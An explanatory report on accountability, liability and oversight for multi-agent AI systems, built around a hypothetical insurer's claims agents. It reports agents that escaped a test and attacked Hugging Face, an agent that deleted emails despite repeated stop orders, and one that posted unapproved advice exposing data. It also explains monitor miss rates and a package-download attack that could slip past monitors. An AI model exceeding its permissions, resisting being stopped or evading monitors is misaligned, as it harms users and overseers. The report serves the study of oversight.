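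Privacy is a more serious objection for an insurer, because its logs would contain customers' medical details and a minute-by-minute account of its handlers' work. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that detailed record-keeping can intensify surveillance and collect more data about workers and users than a dispute requires. Srikumar and Nguyen want privacy protections in the log format from the start, including rules on what to record, who may read it and how long to keep it. The insurer could store a link to a medical report instead of a copy, and let investigators open it only when they have a case to examine. But it should keep the records until the customer's time to complain has run out, because both would lose evidence if it deleted them earlier.

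*When Agents Act Unwatched* also makes the deeper criticism that a trace only records an event, whereas evidence for accountability connects the event to the authority behind it, the responsible party and a procedure that can change the result. A perfect log that only engineers can read does not help the customer with the burst pipe. A short explanation that gives 4 March as the incident date would let the customer spot the error, and a right to appeal would let them get it corrected.

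### Assigning duties before the cause is known

Reid and colleagues propose attaching accountability to roles that the organisation assigns in advance, such as system owner or approver. The head of claims would then have to explain the overpayments and get the 5% rule changed, whether or not anyone worked out how much each agent had contributed. If accountability instead depended on finding the faulty agent, the insurer could avoid answering for the rise in repair prices, because no agent was at fault.

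The customer also gets paid sooner. If a handler can see from the form that the pipe burst on 3 April, the insurer can pay the claim that day, and the product team can work out afterwards whether to change the intake or the assessment agent. The team still needs a diagnosis, since otherwise the same misreading will recur, but a wrong first guess leads to another round of testing without treating the customer unfairly.

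It may be fair to make the head of claims answer for harm that nobody could trace, because the head could still explain it and put it right. Thompson's test would excuse the head from blame if no reasonable person could have noticed the problem, but some blame might be fair here. There was no faulty approval to find, but a monthly chart of average repair costs would have shown a steady climb long before the price reached $1,077.

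The insurer can assign these duties because it controls all four agents and employs the people who run them. But it can't appoint an owner for the plumbing company's agent, and if that agent sends a wrong invoice, the records needed to find out why may be on the plumbing company's computers.

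## Who answers when several organisations are involved?

If the plumbing company doesn't share its records, the insurer may never learn why an invoice was wrong, but it still has to answer to its own customer. IMDA holds that a deployer remains accountable for its agents even when other firms supply parts of the system. The insurer therefore needs information from those firms, and after a loss it may want them to share the cost.

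### Who can assess what

IMDA divides the supply chain into six roles. Suppose the insurer now rents its intake agent from a supplier. The roles might then look like this:

| Role | In the claims system | What it can see or change | What it can assess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the language model | The model, but not the insurer's claims | General weaknesses, and what each new version changes |
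| Platform provider | Hosts the model and runs the agents | Settings, traffic and outages | Security, and separation between customers |
| System provider | Builds the intake agent | The agent's prompt, tools and model version | How well the agent does its own task |
| Tool provider | Runs the payment service | Payment requests, but not the reasons for them | Whether payment limits hold |
| Deployer | The insurer | Handoffs, limits and final payments | The whole workflow, and whether the residual risk is acceptable |
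| End user | A claims handler or customer | One claim at a time | Whether the result fits the facts they know |

One firm can have several roles. The insurer built the other three agents, so it is their system provider as well as the deployer of all four.

Only the insurer can follow a claim from the form to the payment, so it has to assess the whole workflow. But it can't examine how the developer trained the model, and it may not know that the supplier has switched to a new version of the model. Test results from suppliers help with the parts the insurer can't inspect. IMDA also advises deployers to ask for controls such as access keys with limited permissions, a separate identity for each agent and logs of tool use. If a supplier can't provide them, the deployer can look for another product, build its own or give the agent a narrower job.

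### What changes between firms

Inside one company, an investigator can combine the logs of all the agents. Reid and colleagues warn that it may not be possible to link records from different companies. The insurer's log shows that an invoice arrived, and the plumbing company's log shows how its agent wrote the invoice, but without a shared identifier there may be no way to match the two entries. The firms could agree on common identities for their agents and a shared log that reveals tampering. Each firm could also sign its own entries cryptographically, so that it can't later deny having made them, though a signature doesn't prove that an entry is true.

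Some patterns are invisible to each firm on its own, even if its records are perfect. Suppose a repairer's agent bills two insurers $900 each for the same repair. Each insurer has one ordinary invoice and one ordinary payment, so only comparing their records would reveal the double billing.

Testing is harder too, because the insurer can't put the plumbing company's agent in its own sandbox. The best remedy is for the two companies to test their agents together in a shared environment. Otherwise, Reid and colleagues suggest that a firm build a range of plausible partner agents and test against those. The reliability of such a test depends on how accurately the firm guesses what the real agents are like.

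Mistakes also become harder to undo. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company that authorises an agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware, then realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checked its limit only at the start of negotiations, which last several days, so it agrees to a price above $10,000. The company can't cancel the deal on its own, and its practical remedy is the marketplace's dispute process. The agent could have avoided this by checking its authority again just before it committed.

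### What contracts and platform rules can settle

Firms that deal with each other regularly can close some of these gaps by agreement. The insurer might ask for the following terms:

| Subject | Possible term | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Say whether an agent is involved, which model it uses and how it stores data | Facts the other firm does not know |
| Logging | Put a shared claim number, the time and the software version on every message | Entries that are signed but false |
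| Notice of changes | Give 14 days' warning of a new model or invoice format, and keep the old version available meanwhile | Changes that a firm's own supplier did not announce |
| Incident cooperation | Preserve logs and provide a named contact within an hour | Money that has already gone |
| Indemnity | Repay losses that the firm's own faults cause | Losses above the cap, or beyond what the firm can pay |

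Indemnities often fall short because suppliers commonly cap them. If the insurer pays $60,000 a year for its intake agent and the cap equals one year's fees, the supplier would cover about 8% of the $730,000 lost on the one bad day. The insurer would do better to keep its own daily payment cap than to rely on the indemnity.

The contract should also define important terms, for example whether "total" includes materials and tax. Reid and colleagues recommend a dispute clause that specifies which reading of a term is authoritative, because otherwise each firm may insist that its own agent's reading is correct.

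A shared platform can enforce some rules automatically. It can reject messages in the wrong format, verify who owns an agent, or require both agents to confirm the terms before a deal. It can also impose a clearance period, a delay during which either firm can cancel. If payments average $600, a one-day delay on all 1,000 daily claims would hold back about $600,000 at any time. This would give the insurer time to catch mistakes, but every customer would wait a day longer, so the insurer may prefer to delay only unusual payments.

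Reputation scores are less dependable. An agent can build trust over many honest deals and then cheat when the stakes are highest, which Reid and colleagues call last-mile betrayal. The scores are also useless if a dishonest agent can return under a new identity.

A small insurer may have to accept a large developer's standard terms. IMDA advises a deployer that finds gaps in its contracts to reassess whether the deployment meets its risk tolerance. The insurer could, for example, keep the agent but lower its automatic payment limit.

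### What nobody controls in open environments

In an open environment, no party controls which agents take part, which models they run on or whether they keep records. Reid and colleagues cite a study of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that found 506 attempts to plant malicious instructions in 72 hours. They describe two approaches for such settings. The claims system suits the more cautious one, which is to give agents narrow goals and few powers.

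Agents can also harm firms that never chose to deal with them. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, announced that a swarm of agents had broken into part of its systems. Five days later, OpenAI reported that the agents were its own and had escaped a supposedly isolated test. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), METR, a group that evaluates AI models, found that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had carried out the attack. A contract between agent users would not have protected a bystander like Hugging Face, so bystanders have to rely on the general law.

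### Duties and dates under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act assigns most duties to providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. An insurer that builds agents for its own use is both.

Providers of high-risk systems must design them for logging and human oversight. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also requires providers to tell deployers, in the instructions, how accurate the system is, what could foreseeably make it less accurate and which changes are planned. A provider that has reason to think its system breaks the rules must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it and, where applicable, tell deployers.

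The deployer has to follow the instructions, monitor the system and assign competent people to oversee it. It must ensure that any input data it controls is relevant. If it finds a serious risk, it has to suspend use and tell the provider. The deployer and the provider must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months.

A deployer can become the provider of a high-risk system in three ways:

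- It puts its own name on the system.
- It makes a substantial modification, in the sense explained earlier, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of another AI system so that the system becomes high-risk.

The third route is easy to take by accident. Suppose an insurer buys a general office agent and uses it to price life insurance for individuals, a use on the high-risk list. The insurer takes on the provider's duties, including the conformity assessment, even though it has not changed the software.

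These duties do not apply yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as life-insurance pricing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI covered by EU product-safety laws. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) states that the original timetable was a heavy burden because technical standards and national arrangements for conformity assessment were late.

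Orrick adds that the rules will cover a listed system already on the market before December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards, though systems that public authorities use have a separate deadline of August 2030. This gives firms a reason to launch early and then avoid large changes, even ones that would make the system safer.

Even if burst-pipe claims fall outside the high-risk list, the Act's transparency duties have generally applied since 2 August 2026, as Steptoe, another law firm, points out. If the insurer builds an agent that talks to customers, the agent must make clear that it is an AI system unless that is obvious.

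### Product liability and the autonomy defence

The AI Act regulates conduct but does not generally set out who must compensate whom. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive does this for some kinds of harm. It treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to adopt it.

Under the directive, an injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company fails to comply. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the injured person shows that it is likely. A manufacturer remains liable for defects caused by its later updates. If several companies are liable for the same damage,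 the injured person can recover the full amount from any of them.

The directive covers personal injury and damage to private property or data, but not purely financial loss. The insurer therefore could not use it to recover an overpayment, and a customer could not use it to challenge a refused claim. But if an agent in a home leak detector opened a valve by mistake and flooded the house, the customer could claim against the detector's manufacturer. If the insurer had already paid for the damage, it could take over the customer's claim, and its records of what the detector did would be valuable evidence.

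California's law AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A defendant may still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or show that someone else was at fault. So the insurer could not defend itself by saying that its agents acted on their own, but it could present evidence that the plumbing company's invoice was misleading. The person suing must still establish a legal basis for liability.

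### Early cases

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal rejected an argument much like the one AB 316 bars. The airline's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a ticket and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for its chatbot's answers. The tribunal replied that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that a customer had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

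The reasoning would apply naturally to an insurer whose AI agent wrongly tells a customer that a policy covers flooding. But the decision binds no other court, the chatbot only gave information, and the tribunal did not have to divide the loss between the airline and a supplier.

A US case suggests that a supplier may have to answer directly, even when the deployer is also accountable. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleged that recruitment software Workday sold to employers for screening candidates was discriminatory. In 2024 a federal judge let part of the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. The ruling did not decide whether the software discriminated.

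### Proposals in the US Congress

American legislators have proposed several ways to assign liability, but none is yet an established rule the insurer can rely on. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced on 21 July 2026, covers agents that act for consumers on large online platforms. The June draft, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), would require an agent to act with ordinary care and keep real-time records that the user could see. The agent could not pass its authority to another company's agent without the user's specific permission. The second agent would owe the same duties, and no contract could waive them.

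These rules would help preserve accountability across handoffs. But the draft bill covers only platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers, so most insurers' websites would fall outside it. Davis Wright Tremaine also notes that the bill does not address agents that control a user's browser, as an AI browser does when it files an insurance claim. The bill does not specify how consumers, sellers, platforms and agent providers should divide the loss when an agent makes a mistake.

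Other proposals address legal liability. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make both developers and operators of agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents. According to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. That could matter to a bystander such as Hugging Face.

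Two broader drafts also propose a duty of care. One, from March, would place it on developers and deployers (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, 2026). The other, from September, would place it on AI companies and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Depending on its final wording, the override might affect AB 316.

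### Who should bear the loss?

The case for holding the deployer liable is that the deployer chose how the system is used and can limit the damage. A model developer doesn't know that the insurer lets an agent pay $2,000 without review, and can't lower that limit. The customer also knows the insurer and may never have heard of its suppliers. But a deployer cannot repair a defective model. Suppose the developer could fix a defect for $1 million, while each of 5,000 deployers would have to spend $1,000 to work around it. The workarounds would cost $5 million in total, and some small deployers could not afford to compensate anyone if theirs failed.

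Those numbers are a reason to hold the developer liable. Hawley made the moral case at a Senate hearing in September 2026, arguing that agents are products and that people who make them recklessly should answer for the damage. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that the law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress at the same hearing to make developers strictly liable, which means liable even without proof of carelessness. An earlier bill, the AI LEAD Act, would let people sue developers over defective designs and missing warnings, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary.

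A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, so its developer can't anticipate every invoice format or payment limit. If the developer paid for every loss, deployers would have less reason to test their own systems. Product liability avoids part of this problem by requiring a defect, although it can be hard to tell whether one unusual reading of an ambiguous invoice is a defect in the model.

Shared liability gives each firm a reason to take care. Hawley's plan, for instance, would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Dividing the loss is difficult because investigators often can't identify the decisive step, and diffuse harm may not have one. If the victim can collect everything from one firm, which then pursues the others, the victim doesn't have to work out each firm's share. But the firm with the most money may then pay for a bankrupt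 partner's mistakes.

Insurance could cover losses that no single firm can bear, and an insurer can demand tests before it sells a policy. Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, but specialists such as Armilla have begun to sell cover for AI failures.

Shared models make this insurance difficult to price. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance per year of losing $100,000. If the failures are independent, the insurer expects to pay $1 million a year and will almost never pay more than $2 million. If one faulty model update makes all the firms fail together, the average is the same, but the insurer owes $100 million in one year out of a hundred.

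The deployer seems the best party to pay first for customers' losses, with a right to recover from suppliers that caused a defect or broke a contract. A customer should not have to investigate a supply chain before getting paid. Bystanders need a direct claim against whoever built or ran the agents. OpenAI was both developer and deployer in the attack on Hugging Face, so that case does not help to choose between the two.

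### A disputed invoice

Suppose a plumbing company's agent sends invoices that read "Repair 800, materials 400 incl." The company means the $800 includes materials, and the old version of the insurer's rented intake agent read it that way. On Sunday the agent's supplier installs a new model version, which reads the total as $1,200. Over the next five working days the insurer overpays 40 such invoices by $400 each, losing $16,000. No person reviews the payments because each is below $2,000.

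The plumbing company should normally return the extra money, which it was never owed. The harder dispute is over the cost of correcting the payments, say $4,000 in staff time, and any money the company can no longer repay.

The insurer and its supplier can check whether the update mattered by rerunning the invoices, along with copies that state the total clearly, on both versions.

| | Clear invoice | Ambiguous invoice |
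|---|---|---|
| Old model version | Correct | Correct |
| New model version | Correct | $400 too much |

If the results look like this, the loss required both the ambiguous invoice and the update, so the plumbing company can truthfully blame the update and the supplier the invoice. The rerun shows what caused the loss, but to decide who pays, the firms have to look at what each had promised to do.

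The plumbing company should have checked that its agent's invoices could reasonably be read in only one way. If its contract required a single field for the total payable, the original message would show a breach. If the insurer had agreed to accept free text, the company would have a better defence.

The model developer should have tested for changes in how the model reads documents and announced any it found. The supplier should have compared the two versions on real invoices, including ambiguous ones, and warned the insurer before switching. The dated notice and the version number in each log would show whether the warning came before the switch. If the supplier promised 14 days' warning and gave none, it should bear much of the cost. If it gave the warning and the insurer skipped its own review, the insurer has a weak claim.

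The insurer should have tested the new version in the whole workflow and compared each invoice with the repairer's original quote. It also had a duty to act once it knew of the problem. Suppose a claims handler reported the mismatch on Wednesday morning, before that day's payments, but nobody paused them until Friday evening. At eight invoices a day, $6,400 of the loss came before the report and $9,600 after it. The other firms could reasonably refuse to cover the $9,600, since the insurer could have prevented it by pausing payments as soon as it received the report.

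## Can people and monitors catch a failure in time?

After a claims handler reported the misread invoices, the insurer lost another $9,600 because nobody paused the payments for three days. Noticing a failure is only one step in responding to it, and a delay at any step lets the harm grow.

### From the first fault to the repair

Suppose the insurer is having its one bad day of the year, when a fault inflates every payment by $730.

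| Step | In the claims system | What sets the speed |
|---|---|---|
| The failure starts | The agents begin to overpay | The agents |
| A signal appears | The average payment rises | How often software measures it |
| Someone notices | A handler looks at the chart | The handler's attention |
| Someone understands | The handler rules out an ordinary run of large claims | The handler's knowledge and the quality of the records |
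| Someone stops the system | A deputy pauses payments | Who has the authority, and whether the pause works |
| People repair the damage | Staff contact customers and recover the money | Staff, banks and customers |

The agents handle about 42 claims an hour, so the fault costs about $30,000 an hour. If the chart takes an hour to update, the handler looks at it 30 minutes later, needs 45 minutes to understand it and takes another 15 to reach a deputy, the response takes two and a half hours. By then the insurer has overpaid 104 claims by a total of $76,000.

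Software could instead pause payments whenever the average of the last 20 exceeds $900. If correct payments average $600, the ninth inflated payment would push the average over the limit, about 13 minutes after the fault began and with $6,570 lost. The handler would still need 45 minutes to work out what had happened, but no money would leave in the meantime. However, a run of large, genuine claims would also stop payments, and about 42 customers would have to wait for every hour the pause lasted.

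Understanding a failure and repairing the damage are harder to speed up. Reid and colleagues recommend tools that search and summarise traces, and a diagram of how information flows between the agents. These help, but someone still has to decide whether the explanation of the failure is right. Repair may also require staff to write to each of the 104 customers affected by the overpayments.

Early warning signs do not always lead to a timely response. *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked Hugging Face In July* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that researchers later said warning signs had appeared two months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledged that it should have responded faster to some of them. In late August, the company announced changes to its testing and monitoring, according to Newton's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* (2026).

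OpenAI also has a monitor for the coding agents that its own staff use. According to AI News, the monitor rates each session within 30 minutes of its end and alerts staff to possible problems. That is soon enough to discover a pattern of bad behaviour, but too late to prevent an individual harmful action. In 30 minutes the insurer's agents would process another 21 claims. In the long term, OpenAI plans to evaluate actions before they happen.

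### What each safeguard is suited to

An approval checkpoint holds an action until a person approves it. Checkpoints work best for actions that are rare and hard to undo. IMDA also suggests using them for unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median, and letting users add their own checkpoints. It advises organisations to keep approval requests short but clear about the risk, and to let people edit a complicated plan rather than only accept or reject it. For the riskiest actions, an organisation can require the reviewer to write down a reason.

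CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, follows much of this advice. In IMDA's case study, the agent can read files freely but needs approval to edit them, run commands or use the network. It explains complicated commands in plain language, including any side effects. Even after someone has approved a type of command, CodeBuddy can ask for approval again if a later version contains a suspicious addition.

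An organisation must also decide what happens when nobody answers a request. IMDA suggests refusing the action by default. At the insurer, a $5,000 claim that arrives at 3 a.m. would wait until morning.

An automated alert lets work continue while it informs a person. Alerts suit patterns that no single action reveals, such as a rising average or repeated failed attempts to use a tool. They are a poor choice if the harm will be complete and permanent before anyone reads them.

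Agents that monitor other agents can make judgements that are too numerous for people and too vague for fixed rules. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how a second model checks Claude Code, the company's coding agent, by comparing each potentially dangerous action with what the user asked for. The second model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one might lead it to allow something harmful.

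The monitor checks each task that one agent gives another, and checks again when the work comes back. The first check is needed because the second agent receives the first agent's instruction as if it came from the user, so an unauthorised task would look authorised. The second is needed in case the second agent has read hidden instructions while working. The insurer's agents would need similar checks, since its payment agent cannot tell whether a customer asked for what the assessment agent passes on.

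An automatic halt suits limits that software can measure, like the $900 average. In auto mode, the software stops the agent and calls for a person after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session. In a multi-agent system the halt has to reach every agent, so Reid and colleagues recommend that shutting down a supervising agent should also shut down any agents it started. The system must also stop in a safe state, so the payment agent does not repeat a payment when it restarts.

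Rollback, which restores an earlier state, works well for files, settings and database records if the organisation has kept the old versions, but it cannot unsend an email. If the insurer held unusual payments for an hour before release, it could still cancel them during that time. Partnership on AI recommends layering safeguards before actions, during them and across several steps, because no single safeguard will catch every failure.

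### Why people stop checking

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) described the main difficulty long before AI agents existed. Designers automate the parts of a job they can, and leave a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people are bad at paying attention to a display on which almost nothing happens, and they lose skills they seldom use. The operator therefore has to handle the hardest situations with little practice.

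*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, reviewed later experiments. It distinguished complacency, in which people check an automated system too little, from automation bias, in which they trust its output too readily. Complacency appeared mainly when other tasks competed for people's attention. Automation bias led people to miss problems that the system had not flagged and to follow its advice when it was wrong. Both complacency and automation bias affected experts as well as novices.

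The handler who approved $25,000 for a $250 invoice because the assessment agent's reasons sounded plausible made the second kind of mistake. Approval fatigue is a different problem, caused by too many requests. Someone answering the eightieth request of the day may click "approve" without forming an opinion about it. Sending fewer requests reduces fatigue, but if there are too few, people's attention wanders. Reid and colleagues warn that oversight can decay in this way long before a failure gets through and reveals it.

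### Studies of people supervising agents

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest recent experiment. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers to do coding work with an agent that asked permission for its actions. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run.

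Only 143 of 1,053 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command they were shown. Anthropic's automated monitor blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Approval fatigue would predict this drop, though some of it could reflect differences between the people who saw few requests and those who saw many.

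Adding the human testers to the monitor would barely have helped. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, because the testers caught only six of the 116 that the monitor missed. That catch rate of about 5%, compared with 13.6% for all the commands, suggests that these commands were also harder for people to catch. An insurer that puts a tired handler behind an automated monitor shouldn't assume that each will catch what the other misses.

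The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose own files were at risk. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that its monitor works. Comparing only catches would favour a monitor that blocked everything, but Anthropic's engineering account partly addresses this concern by reporting that the monitor wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by the company's staff. Despite these limitations, the experiment makes it hard to defend a control that consists of one person approving a long series of commands.

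Other evidence comes from ordinary use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code as they gain experience. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* examined 230 agent-written code changes that projects accepted in May and June 2026.

| What people did | How often | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Approved a request for permission | 93% in an earlier account, 97% by August 2026 | Anthropic |
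| Rejected a plan that the agent proposed | 39% | Anthropic |
| Let the agent run with full automatic approval | About 20% of new users' sessions, over 40% for users with 750 sessions | Anthropic |
| Interrupted the agent while it worked | 5% of turns for new users, about 9% for experienced ones | Anthropic |
| Accepted an agent's code with no human reviewer on record | 44.3% of changes | Amplifying |

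Reviewers who approve 97% of requests may still be reading them. If ten actions in 10,000 are harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. IMDA suggests treating a low refusal rate as a sign of rubber-stamping, but this works only if the organisation knows roughly how many requests should be refused. IMDA's other indicator, unusually short response times, is more useful because nobody can check a repair invoice in two seconds. The 39% rejection rate for plans shows that people object when a question engages them, although they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because it is dangerous.

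Anthropic interprets the rise in both automatic approvals and interruptions as a sign that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the work, stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, but the reasons for interrupting are mostly mundane. Users most often interrupted to provide missing technical context or corrections (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. So the figures show that people remain involved, but don't measure how many dangerous actions they catch.

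OpenAI writes that users of its coding agent, Codex, similarly approve commands without fully understanding the consequences, because of fatigue, a lack of expertise or both. A sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff had given standing approval to every command that begins with "python", which covers nearly anything a program can do.

### How many alerts can people review?

Suppose that ten of the insurer's 10,000 daily actions are harmful. A monitor catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest:

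10 × 0.90 = 9 real alerts

9,990 × 0.02 ≈ 200 false alarms

At three minutes each, the 209 alerts take almost ten and a half hours to review. A reviewer with seven working hours could read 140 and would leave 69 unread, including about three of the nine real ones. Because there are 22 false alarms for every real alert, the reviewer will soon learn to expect a false one. If reviewers recognise only half of the real alerts they read, even a team with enough staff to read every alert will stop only 4.5 of the ten harmful actions, although the monitor detects 90% of them.

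Making the agents safer doesn't reduce the reviewers' work much. If only one action a day were harmful, the monitor would still raise about 200 alerts, and reviewers would have even less reason to take each one seriously.

The insurer could monitor only high-stakes actions. If 1,000 of the daily actions are payments or decisions that lead directly to payments, and these include eight of the ten harmful actions, the number of alerts falls from 209 to 27. One person can review those alerts in under an hour and a half.

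| What the insurer monitors | Alerts a day | Real alerts | Harmful actions missed | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 actions | 209 | 9 | 1 | 10.4 hours |
| Only 1,000 high-stakes actions | 27 | About 7 | About 3 | 1.4 hours |
| All actions, with a second screening | 48 | About 8 | About 2 | 2.4 hours |

The narrower monitor misses two more harmful actions a day, but reviewers have time to read every alert. The change is worthwhile if the missed actions do little damage or staff can easily undo them, but a mistake if one of them is a false note in a customer's file, which might affect that customer's claims for months.

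The last row uses error rates from Anthropic's auto mode. Its first screening is fast and deliberately cautious, and wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions. By itself, it would give the insurer about 860 alerts a day, or 43 hours of reading. A slower model then reconsiders each flagged action, which cuts the false alarm rate to 0.4%. But this second screening also clears some harmful actions, and it raised the share that got through from 6.6% to 17% in a test on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true figure could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented.

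OpenAI made a similar trade-off for an agent that reviews code. It let the agent catch somewhat fewer problems in order to reduce false alarms, because people bypass tools that are slow or noisy. Computer security teams have struggled with false alarms for years. Srikumar and Nguyen report that analysts face thousands of alerts a day, and that 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout.

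Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum number of reviews per person. When the queue exceeds that number, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or call in more reviewers. Slowing the system is better than overloading reviewers, because people will notice and complain about late claim payments, but nobody sees that a reviewer has stopped reading. The insurer could also plant known errors among the alerts to measure how many its reviewers catch.

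Human approval is more practical for an agent that rarely does anything permanent. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents using Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, 10,000 actions would include 80 irreversible ones, few enough for people to approve each one properly. This is harder for the insurer because it makes up to 1,000 payments a day.

### Two incidents in early 2026

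In March 2026, an employee at Meta asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer used an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent then posted an answer without the engineer's approval, as The Information first reported. Another employee followed the advice, which was wrong. For almost two hours, engineers could see sensitive company and user data that they had no permission to access, according to Landymore's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* puts the time at over two hours.

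Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. According to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, the company said that nobody had mishandled user data and that there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the access. A spokesperson stressed that the agent had only answered a question and was labeled as a bot. The spokesperson said the employee knew it was a bot and could have avoided the problem by making other checks.

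Meta's explanation is probably accurate but incomplete. The approval checkpoint failed first, because the agent could post without permission. The next safeguard, human understanding, failed when the second employee saw the advice and did not recognise that it was wrong, which is the kind of mistake automation bias produces. Labelling the advice as machine-generated made no difference, because the label did not show whether the advice was correct. The response then took two hours, but that total does not separate the time Meta needed to notice the exposure from the time it needed to end it. Requiring a second person to approve any change that widens access to data would have given Meta another chance to prevent the exposure.

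The other incident happened in February to Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. Yue was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to manage a personal email account, and had told it to suggest which messages to archive or delete but to do nothing without permission. It deleted more than 200 emails anyway, according to TechBriefly (2026).

The developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's account and described the screenshots. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing. Yue told it not to do that at 6:01, to stop at 6:02, and to stop again, in capitals, at 6:03. The agent kept running commands. International Business Times UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that Yue ran to the computer and ended all the agent's processes by hand.

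Yue noticed and understood the failure within about a minute, but her messages did not stop it. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, readers told Yue that OpenClaw has a built-in command that responds to a plain "stop". If so, her longer messages did not trigger it. An emergency control should not depend on exact wording, which someone in a hurry may not remember.

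The safeguard had failed earlier because the agent lost its instruction to wait for permission. The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was so large that the software had to compress the earlier conversation to make room, and the compressed version left the instruction out. Yue called this a rookie mistake and blamed complacency. The failure illustrates why a pilot should resemble real use, and why an approval rule belongs in software that the agent cannot bypass. The agent only had to make suggestions, so Yue could have given it permission to read emails but not to delete them.

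Each incident involved one agent. In the insurer's system, whoever presses the stop button would have to halt four agents and any payment already moving between them.

### Monitor agents or restrict them?

Better permissions would have saved Yue's emails without any monitoring, which is the basic argument for restricting what agents can do. Srikumar and Nguyen agree that restrictions matter, but object that relying on them alone means assuming someone can predict the failures. They want companies to start building monitoring now, before a serious public failure forces them to.

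In August, Willison (2026) agreed that auto mode was better than asking people to approve every few steps, but remained worried about the 11% of dangerous commands it missed. Willison also described an attack that might defeat any such monitor. The instructions for testing some software tell the agent to first download a package, which then steals the user's data. The download looks innocent because downloading packages is a normal part of testing. Willison would prefer to find a practical way to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

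Anthropic has some evidence against this pessimism. Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, tried to hijack three Claude models in auto mode with hidden instructions. None of its 720 attempts succeeded, but they consisted of 72 scenarios repeated ten times each. If the scenarios are the independent trials, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound on the attack success rate of 3/72, or about 4%. The testers had also designed the attacks to work against an older model, and real attackers can keep inventing new scenarios. In a separate test by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the monitor missed 12% of synthetic attacks at first and 7% after improvements.

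The extra computing that monitoring requires is a weaker argument against it than it used to be. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut the extra computing for one set of monitors from 23% to about 1% by running a lightweight check on everything and a full analysis only on what that check flagged. For example, if the full analysis adds 23% when it covers all traffic, it adds only 0.46% when it covers 2% of traffic, so a lightweight check that adds about 0.5% would bring the total to about 1%.

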